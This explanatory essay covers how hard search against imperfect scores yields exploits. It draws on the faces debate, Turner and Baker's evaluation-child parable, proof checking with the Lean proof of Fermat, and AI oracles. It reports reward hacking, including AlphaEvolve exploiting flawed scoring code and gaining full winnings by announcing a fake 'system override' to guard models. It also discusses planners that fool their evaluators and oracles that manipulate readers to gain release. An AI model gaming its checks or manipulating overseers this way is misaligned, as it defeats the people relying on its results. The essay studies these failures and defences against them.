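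Raising w therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty. If the one exploit in a million has a predicted liking of 99% and every other file has 50%, the exploit's share of the output is about 0.1% with w = 10 and 99.9% with w = 30. Changing this one setting can therefore move the system from sampling to something close to maximising. A participant in the debate reported that in diffusion models that generate plans of action, more guidance likewise gave plans with higher predicted value that were less and less realistic.

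### The dispute over faces

That debate began with a 2009 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human value is fragile. If a machine's goals left out one part of what people value, such as avoiding boredom, the machine might repeat a single perfect moment for ever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace showed eight faces from a website of generated portraits, without picking the best, and noted that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen, though one had once come out as neon green goo.

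Grace notes that people's values differ from one another's, and that one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection. She argues that a machine whose values differed from ours by a similar amount might be no worse than a stranger. How far learned values end up from the ones in the examples is an open question, but Grace thinks the distance could be very small if training avoids producing a system that only pretends to have the right values. She writes that if a machine learned her values as well as networks learn faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

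Nate Soares, the author of the stamp-collector essay, replied on Twitter that he would take notice when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that an AI can work out what a face is, but argued that the image it rates most face-like of all doesn't look much like a human face. He said this was only one of his objections.

Several people answered that generators don't work by maximising faceness. The portraits came from StyleGAN, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Setting all those numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives a normal face. To get a monstrous face, someone would have to search for the picture that gets the highest score from the discriminator, the network trained to tell real photographs from generated ones. People don't use the system that way unless they want a horrifying image.

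Soares's defenders said that this was their point. People avoid that search because they know it would fail, and a machine that reshapes the world to get as much as possible of what it values would be doing that kind of search. Someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable way to recognise one, and being able to write typical essays isn't enough.

Both sides are right about different systems. Grace's example is good evidence that learning from examples seldom leaves out a whole component of a complicated concept, so an evaluator trained on many ratings would probably still take plot into account when scoring films. But Soares's claim is about the evaluator's highest score, and the example isn't evidence about that because the website never searches for it. Nobody in the debate reported running the search on a face discriminator, and one participant who predicted strange results acknowledged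 this. The closest evidence is the 2014 experiment on image classifiers, where most of the high-confidence images were unrecognisable.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the more general worry that people may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned a strange set of images that merely overlaps with pictures of birds. Nobody would notice the difference on ordinary photographs.

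Something similar may be true of brains. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* describes research on cells in the visual system that fire strongly at faces and much less at other objects. The research examined whether these cells respond to faces as a category or to visual features that faces happen to contain. A program that repeatedly altered pictures based on the cells' recorded activity found images that excited them about as much as faces did. One cell doesn't determine a person's whole judgement, but the finding suggests that a brain can recognise faces very well using cells that may respond most strongly to something other than a face.

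Another participant pointed out that faces are an unusually easy case because people recognise them almost perfectly. People are much worse at recognising good states of the world, or plans that lead to them. A network trained on their judgements would learn what looks good to them, so a generator trained to score well on that network could produce things that only look good. Video falls between the two cases, because viewers immediately notice a melted face but may not notice that a documentary is false.

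Sampling also has drawbacks. One of Soares's defenders argued that a generator that stays close to its training data sacrifices quality to produce typical results. This does little harm with faces, which are common in photographs. He predicted that it would be very hard to get a good face out of a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces. A studio that wanted a film better than any in existence would have a similar problem. Imitation also copies the flaws in the training data, so if 1% of the training videos are manipulative, a perfect imitator makes manipulative videos 1% of the time.

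### The parable of the two children

Turner and Baker's argument, also from 2022, is about agents that make plans. They criticise a design in which one part of an AI proposes plans, another part evaluates them, and the first part aims only for a high evaluation. They illustrate it with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and who can choose what he will care about, meaning what his decisions depend on.

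One version of the son, evaluation-child, cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well. He uses a mental model of her to rate each plan and picks the one with the highest rating. The other version, value-child, cares about working hard and behaving well, so he drops any plan he expects to leave him idle.

At first the two children act alike. Then evaluation-child learns more about his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unknowingly rates plans near the gym a little too highly. He therefore spends more time there and less on his work. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger errors. Perhaps scribbling certain signs on a blackboard and tilting his head to the left at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child could discover the same fact about his mother but would have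 no use for it, since scribbling signs isn't hard work.

Once both are far more intelligent than any human, the highest rating might go to a plan for building a machine that persuades the modelled mother to give full marks, whatever else the machine does. Turner and Baker add a counting argument like the one about tied files. If building such a machine takes fewer steps than persuading her directly, then plans that build the machine vastly outnumber the other plans that get full marks.

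Evaluation-child judges every future by a fixed rule, just as an agent designed to avoid reward tampering does. He exploits the rule by finding the plans it rates incorrectly. He doesn't damage the evaluator, and the mother's real opinion plays no part in his choice.

The objection is to making a high rating the goal, not to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but he wants a fun day. He would be like evaluation-child if he only wanted to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. A director can likewise compare three endings by instinct without wanting to fool that instinct. With only three options, any error in the winner's rating is also likely to be small.

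In a follow-up essay, Turner compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that both would make diamonds however intelligent they became, but that a machine that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not, even if the evaluations were carefully designed. He concludes that the goals "diamonds" and "plans somebody rates as producing diamonds" differ by more than a small error.

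### Exhaustive search as an ideal

Many theories of intelligence treat exhaustive search as the ideal that real minds approximate. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent, considers every possible sequence of actions and takes the one with the highest expected reward. This ideal is appealing because there seems to be no reason not to check one more plan if doing so takes no extra effort, since a plan that turns out worse can be ignored.

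Turner and Baker reply that this advice is sound for everyday plans but not for a search over all possible plans, because the evaluator may not recognise that the extra plan is worse. In one of their examples, a panel of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. Among all possible plans there is probably one whose contents would impair the panel's minds and make them write down an enormous number. If the evaluator is instead a formula that counts diamonds a century from now, it may have a maximum that nobody foresaw, or the search may select a plan for which the forecast is badly wrong. They argue that giving the lowest possible score to anything suspicious doesn't help, because a rule that catches every bad plan amounts to an evaluator that is right about all plans.

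They also think the problem has little to do with how complicated the goal is. They expect a sufficiently intelligent planner to exploit the evaluator even if the task is to pet dogs, plant flowers or move a single strawberry. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the planner. These are personal estimates, based mainly on the fact that researchers have looked for such evaluators for years without finding one.

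A reader of the essay argued that an agent that searches exhaustively goes wrong because it considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never what would happen if it chose its plans by exhaustive search. If it did, it could foresee that the search would give it a plan that fools its evaluator, and it would choose another method.

Turner and Baker agree that an exhaustive search of video files would return one that exploits the evaluator. But they deny that a capable system has to resemble such a search, so they would advise the owners of the video machine to give up the search instead of trying to perfect the score.

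### Turner's case against robust scoring

Turner went further. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* criticises a three-step strategy: write down an objective that captures what people want, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. The first step requires robust grading, meaning a score that stays right however hard a clever agent tries to raise it. Turner calls this "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and suspects it is harder than the whole problem of building a safe AI.

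The claim that maximising a score is unnecessary depends on what a training score does. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, such as those that made a robot put away rubbish. The trained network need not end up seeking rewards. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. On this view, a crude reward for picking up diamonds might produce an agent that seeks diamonds, even though maximising the same reward over all possible plans would be disastrous.

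Turner's evidence is that human values arose in something like this way. Brains have reward circuits, but people don't care only about activating them, and nobody supplied a score that would have been safe to maximise. This is the only known case of minds developing human values, so it is some evidence. But the training took place in human bodies and societies, and some people do pursue the reward itself.

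Small imperfections also do less harm in an agent of this kind. Turner describes a liking for sweets as thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet when one is in view. A person who lost a few of these habits would still like sweets. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. In an exhaustive search, a single plan that the evaluator badly overrates is enough to spoil the result.

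### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted the point about agents that aim at evaluations but doubted that the alternative was any safer. In nearly every proposal, he wrote, people supply information about what is good, which shapes the plans an AI chooses, and the danger is that something goes wrong along the way. In the parable, the mother simply succeeds in giving value-child the right values. Shah asked why she wouldn't instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

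Turner answered that values needn't be perfect, as with the sweets. Shah replied that he was worried about wrong habits, not missing ones. If an AI in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and its trainers reward it because they think the diamonds are real, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or if they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz. Similarly, a film-making AI could learn to value looking accurate if its trainers rewarded documentaries that they wrongly believed.

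Another participant defended Turner by arguing that designers of an agent that aims at diamonds only have to give it that aim, while designers of an agent that aims at good evaluations must also build an evaluator it can't exploit. Shah thought both tasks depended on judging the AI's behaviour correctly, since designers who can't do that will reward the wrong things in training. If they can, they already have a good evaluator. Judging behaviour could include inspecting the AI's reasoning, so an evaluator might reject a plan because of how the AI arrived at it, without predicting all the plan's consequences.

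Shah admitted that the argument was loose. An 80% solution might be enough to instil good values, while an evaluator that an AI tries to exploit might need to be more than 99% right. Turner's proposal may have a real advantage here. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one film in a billion. If the AI makes a million films in training, and they are no more likely than others to fool the evaluator, there is only about a 0.1% chance that it ever rewards an overrated one. An exhaustive search with the same evaluator could return one every time. But the assumption about the training films becomes less realistic as the AI gets better at earning rewards. The other participant ended by calling Turner's kind of agent more promising on balance, but not obviously so.

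### Plans that exploit the agent's own values

Several commenters argued that value-child has an evaluator too: his own values. One of them considered a programmer who wants an AI to make diamonds. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, it will find a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make lots of diamonds but that the programmer considers an exploit. The conflict seems to disappear only because the value-child story leaves out the programmer.

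A second commenter said that when he considers more options in his own planning, he is more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to find one that fools him. A third gave a fatal example in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would help him concentrate, and asks a friend to operate.

Turner agreed that value-child can make such mistakes, and that one part of a mind can deceive another. For example, a desire for luxury might lead someone to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how much the purchase would help the economy, so that their desire to help people supports it too. But value-child wants to avoid these errors rather than find them, because they lead to less hard work. The better he understands his own thinking, the better he can avoid plans he is likely to misjudge.

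This reply is more convincing about motives than about results. Turner's sketch of a diamond-making planner starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, accepts one if it raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. That is a search with feedback, like the program that flipped 800 bits one at a time, and it can gradually reach plans for which the predictions are wrong, even if the agent has no wish to find them. Sensible suggested changes and the agent's ability to plan how to plan protect it from this.

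Shah thought an agent that aims at evaluations could have the same protections. He also described a case where the difference in motives is hard to see. A diamond-making AI finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and it has to decide whether the products are still diamonds. Even a 0.001% saving is worth a lot across all its factories, so it keeps examining borderline cases. From outside, this looks much like a search for weak points in its idea of a diamond.

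### How selection by score returns

A diffusion generator has no aims, so it resembles neither child, but training it on a score can still be unsafe. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates reward hacking with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. A genie carries out Midas's inaccurate wish. Gradient training can similarly make a generator satisfy an inaccurate score, without any agent that plans or wants anything.

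One participant in the faces dispute predicted that a generator would start making weird pictures if engineers stopped training its discriminator but kept training the generator. CORE later reported a similar failure with videos, in which the output of a generator trained against a fixed reward model collapsed within 100 updates. Turner's chisel argument explains why a trained agent might not pursue its reward, but it doesn't cover this case well. Here the training itself follows the evaluator's gradients, so a generator can learn to produce exploits even if nothing inside it represents the reward.

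Selection can also return through the choice of training data. Suppose engineers keep the top-scoring tenth of a large batch of videos from a generator, train the next generator to imitate those, and repeat. If each generator imitates perfectly, after six rounds the videos will be of the kind that originally scored in the top millionth, which amounts to a search of about 20 bits. An exploit that always scored highest and began as one video in a billion would by then be one in a thousand. After nine rounds the generator would make nothing else, even though every generator had only imitated its training data.

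Nobody has to plan such a series. If users post generated videos, a platform promotes those with the most watch time, and developers train the next generator on popular videos, then each generator learns from the most-watched videos made by the previous one.

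## Scores that can withstand a hard search

If the score is accurate for every file, the error E is always zero, so the highest-scoring file is also the best one and a harder search can only help. No film evaluator meets this standard, but programs that check mathematical proofs come very close.

### A search for a proof

Suppose a machine goes through every text file of up to ten megabytes, looking for a proof of one theorem. It runs each file through a proof checker, which reads proofs written in a formal language and accepts a file only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the earlier steps. For example, if earlier steps establish A and "if A then B", a later step may state B. An accepted file scores 1 and any other file scores 0. The intended value is also 1 for a proof and 0 for anything else.

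A file can't win by being persuasive. Its author could fill the comments with flattery or claim that famous mathematicians have approved the argument, but the checker skips comments and has no rule that accepts a claim of approval as a step. Strangeness doesn't help either, since a file of random characters almost certainly fails at once. A bizarre proof with ten thousand unexplained cases passes if every step is valid, but then it is a real proof, which is what the owners wanted.

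Engineers can test a reward model only on a sample of files, but the argument for trusting a proof checker applies to every file. If the axioms are true and each rule derives only true statements from true statements, then every line of an accepted proof is true, including the conclusion. This holds no matter how many files the machine has tried or how it found them.

More searching therefore only improves the odds of finding a valid proof. If a generator writes a valid proof with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one valid proof in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the chance is 63% after a million attempts and 99.995% after ten million. With a flawed reward model, the same formula gave the chance that the winner came from the unreliable part of the ranking.

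Many proofs will tie with a score of 1. As with tied videos, a random choice will probably return a short proof with a lot of meaningless padding, but here the result is still valid.

### Bugs and misstated theorems

The score can still differ from the intent if the checker has a bug. Suppose one file in a trillion from the generator is a false proof that the checker accepts. If one file in a million is a real proof, only about one accepted file in a million is false. For a harder theorem, where one file in 10^15 is a real proof, 99.9% of accepted files are false. If the theorem is false, every accepted file exploits a bug in the checker.

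People can also state the theorem wrongly. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Someone might type "above 2 and below 3". No whole number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and a proof takes a line or two. The checker would correctly accept that proof, but the owners still wouldn't have a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

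Some loopholes are deliberate features. The proof language Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof, and it lets a file add its own axioms. A file that adds Fermat's theorem as an axiom can prove it in one line, so the owners need to reject files that use either feature.

### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes it as the largest Lean proof ever written. It has 13 million lines, so the line breaks alone would not fit in a ten-megabyte file.

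Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a review in which an agent approved a minor theorem based on an argument about a particular case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. The reviewer had found the argument plausible, but Lean would not have accepted it as a proof of the false statement.

The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems used in its proof were true, so Anthropic's team also checked the whole proof together. They built it as a single project, with a test that fails if any "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) remains or if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the theorem exactly matched a reference statement and ran the proof through Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. A separately written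 kernel also accepted the proof, so the proof could be invalid only if both kernels missed the error.

People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The build also derives the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main public library, so a flawed definition in the 13 million lines can't weaken the final result.

In November, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that 1,000 agents running a newer model had done the same job in 30 hours. The faster search doesn't make an accepted proof less trustworthy.

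But the check tests only whether the files contain a proof. Claude described the result as unreadable as mathematics, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project word for word. If the owners had wanted a proof that people could learn from, there would have been a large gap between this score and what they wanted.

The gap is wider when a program checks only a model's final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such a check can encourage guessing and invented reasoning, because it ignores how the model reached its answer.

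### A check with a leak

A program with no learned parts can also give wrong scores. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that do best on a test the user writes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it sometimes exploited the test instead of solving the problem.

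One problem was about graphs, which are networks of points connected by edges. The edge density is the share of pairs of points that have an edge between them, and the triangle density is the share of triples in which all three points are connected to each other. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. Mathematicians already knew the answer, which forms a curve on a chart.

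AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on the chart. The scoring program connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. The measured area soon fell below the area under the true curve, which no set of graphs can achieve.

The mistake was joining the points with straight lines. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a line between two points on it can pass below the curve. For example, a large graph with an edge density of 1/2 can have no triangles, and at 2/3 the lowest possible triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. The search had placed its points to gain as much as possible from this error.

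The researchers replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for all large graphs. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding edges can raise the triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density. They therefore drew two lines from each point, a horizontal one to the left and one with a slope of 3 to the right. The area under these lines can't be smaller than the true area, so no choice of graphs could score better than the real optimum. The search then converged on the correct curve.

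In another problem, the scoring program estimated integrals numerically, and the search kept finding highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. The researchers could recognise both failures because they knew what scores were possible, but someone searching for the best film has no known maximum to compare with.

Using a language model inside the test adds another weakness. In one puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, played by cheap language models, to find the door with the largest prize. It soon found a perfect logical strategy for winning $110, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood the complicated questions. After many rewordings, it earned the full $110 by announcing a fake "system override" that ordered the guards to tell the truth.

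*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve still have to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", although the programs that propose solutions can use any method once the checker is correct.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A forecast can't be proved in advance. Events eventually show whether it was right, but the forecast can influence those events. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. In both designs, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers into releasing it.

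The counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. On a small random share of occasions, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and calculates a score automatically. On all other occasions, people read the answer, but the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true result, o is the oracle's answer and S measures accuracy. One suitable S is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Manipulating readers gains the oracle nothing, because it has readers only when its reward is zero.

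Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with forecasts of the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit, such as 6. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a published forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast.

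The drawback is that the oracle's forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads them, so they can be wrong once people do. The questions must also have outcomes that a machine can measure. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. After hiding an answer, the owners also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and describe a world in which people read the second one's answer.

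This design can't score a film by its viewer's reaction, because a film that nobody watches gets no reaction. Showing the film in the scored cases would reward manipulation again. The owners could instead ask the oracle how a viewer would rate a particular film, then hide the forecast and show the film. That would reward accurate forecasts, but if a viewer would give a manipulative film a 10, the accurate forecast is 10. A search for the highest forecast could then return that film.

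### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its owners consider safe. People read its answer, and later events determine its reward. For example, it might choose from a list of companies the one whose shares it expects to do best, earning 1 if that company comes first and 0 if it comes last. It can still influence events, but only through the answers on the list. Naming a company, for instance, may push up its share price.

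This rules out most of the answers an oracle could give. If the owners don't want to write a list, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Splitting a longer answer between two oracles can defeat this limit. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half, but the halves might be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the owners can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

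Georgiev and colleagues used a similar restriction in a game where AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a language model. AlphaEvolve learned to word its questions so that the model revealed the function. They then limited the model's answers to "yes" or "no", which worked better, although the answers were often wrong.

A short list works when the score is the viewer's own reaction, whereas the counterfactual design does not. A studio could let a search choose the highest-rated of 1,000 finished films that careful reviewers had approved. The result would be at least as good as the worst film on the list, but no better than the best.

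### Tougher judges of taste

Owners who need a wider search can try to make the evaluator harder to exploit, for example by combining several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose three models give an honest film 8, 8 and 9, and an exploit 10, 10 and 6. The exploit has the higher average, but the honest film has the higher minimum. Pessimistic scoring can use the lowest of the three scores, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models. Both methods can unfairly penalize original work, because a brilliant film that one model underrates may also get 10, 10 and 6.

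The benefit of taking the lowest score from several models depends on whether they make different mistakes. Gui and colleagues proved that when the frequency of errors falls exponentially with their size, a harder search raises the winner's value only up to a plateau. Suppose one film in ten is good, and errors become e (about 2.72) times rarer with each extra point. With one model, the winner of a very long search is good about 23% of the time. Using the lowest score from three models with independent errors raises this to 69%, and from five models to 94%. If all the models also share an error that follows the same pattern, the figure stays at 23% however many models there are.

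When errors are heavy-tailed, an ensemble only delays the decline in the winner's value as the search grows. In the earlier example, where the chance of an error above x was 1/x², the highest-scoring of a million files had an average value of 0.003. Scoring each file by the lowest of three independent models' scores raises this average to about 0.7, but it falls below 0.1 when the search covers a trillion files.

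Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles on text. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic scoring with an ensemble nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N searches, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Ensembles worked better if their models had separate initial training and not just separate fine-tuning. The tests on visual puzzles showed that current models also share many errors.

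Another defence is to measure where a search starts to do harm and stop there. Gui and colleagues used half of their test data to choose a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check it. The method reliably identified where a limit would help. However, it requires answers already known to be right or wrong, and it has no guarantee of working for larger searches than those tested.

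The evaluator's input also matters. In one test, the researchers had a reward model choose among answers to mathematics problems. When the model was given both the question and the answer, its accuracy showed no clear decline with up to 256 candidates. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was about six percentage points lower at 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual layout, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the failure.

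Another option is to retrain the reward model alongside the generator, as CORE does, but Wang and colleagues warn that the two may end up with the same blind spots.

Human judges may also do better with more time and help. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in three days of lectures. Two months into checking it, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The extra time helped because mathematicians could agree on what counted as a gap.

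A viewer with a week and a fact-checker could similarly discover that a documentary was false. Extra time helps less if the film changes how the viewer judges it. In Armstrong's siren world, the inspector finds more reasons to approve with every further look. The measurements above come from reward models scoring text, so they can't show how far time or help would delay overoptimisation with human viewers.

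### Why "a good video" has no exact check

HorizonMath, a benchmark described in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), consists of problems that are hard to solve but have solutions a program can check. Making a good film is also hard, but no program can check whether a film is good. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but that only some fields have one.

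A program can check some requirements for a video exactly, such as whether the file plays, whether it lasts 80 seconds and whether it ever flashes more than three times a second. A blank 80-second video passes all three checks. The owners could add a rule against blank screens, but excluding every worthless file would require a complete definition of a good video, which nobody has.

Mathematicians can fix a theorem's statement before the search begins, and they agree on the rules for proving it. But two viewers can disagree about a film without either being mistaken, and a film can change its viewer's idea of what makes a film good.

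The owners could define a good video as, for example, one that its viewer still rates 10 out of 10 a year later. A computer could check that rating exactly. But the highest score could then go to a video that had permanently lowered the viewer's standards.
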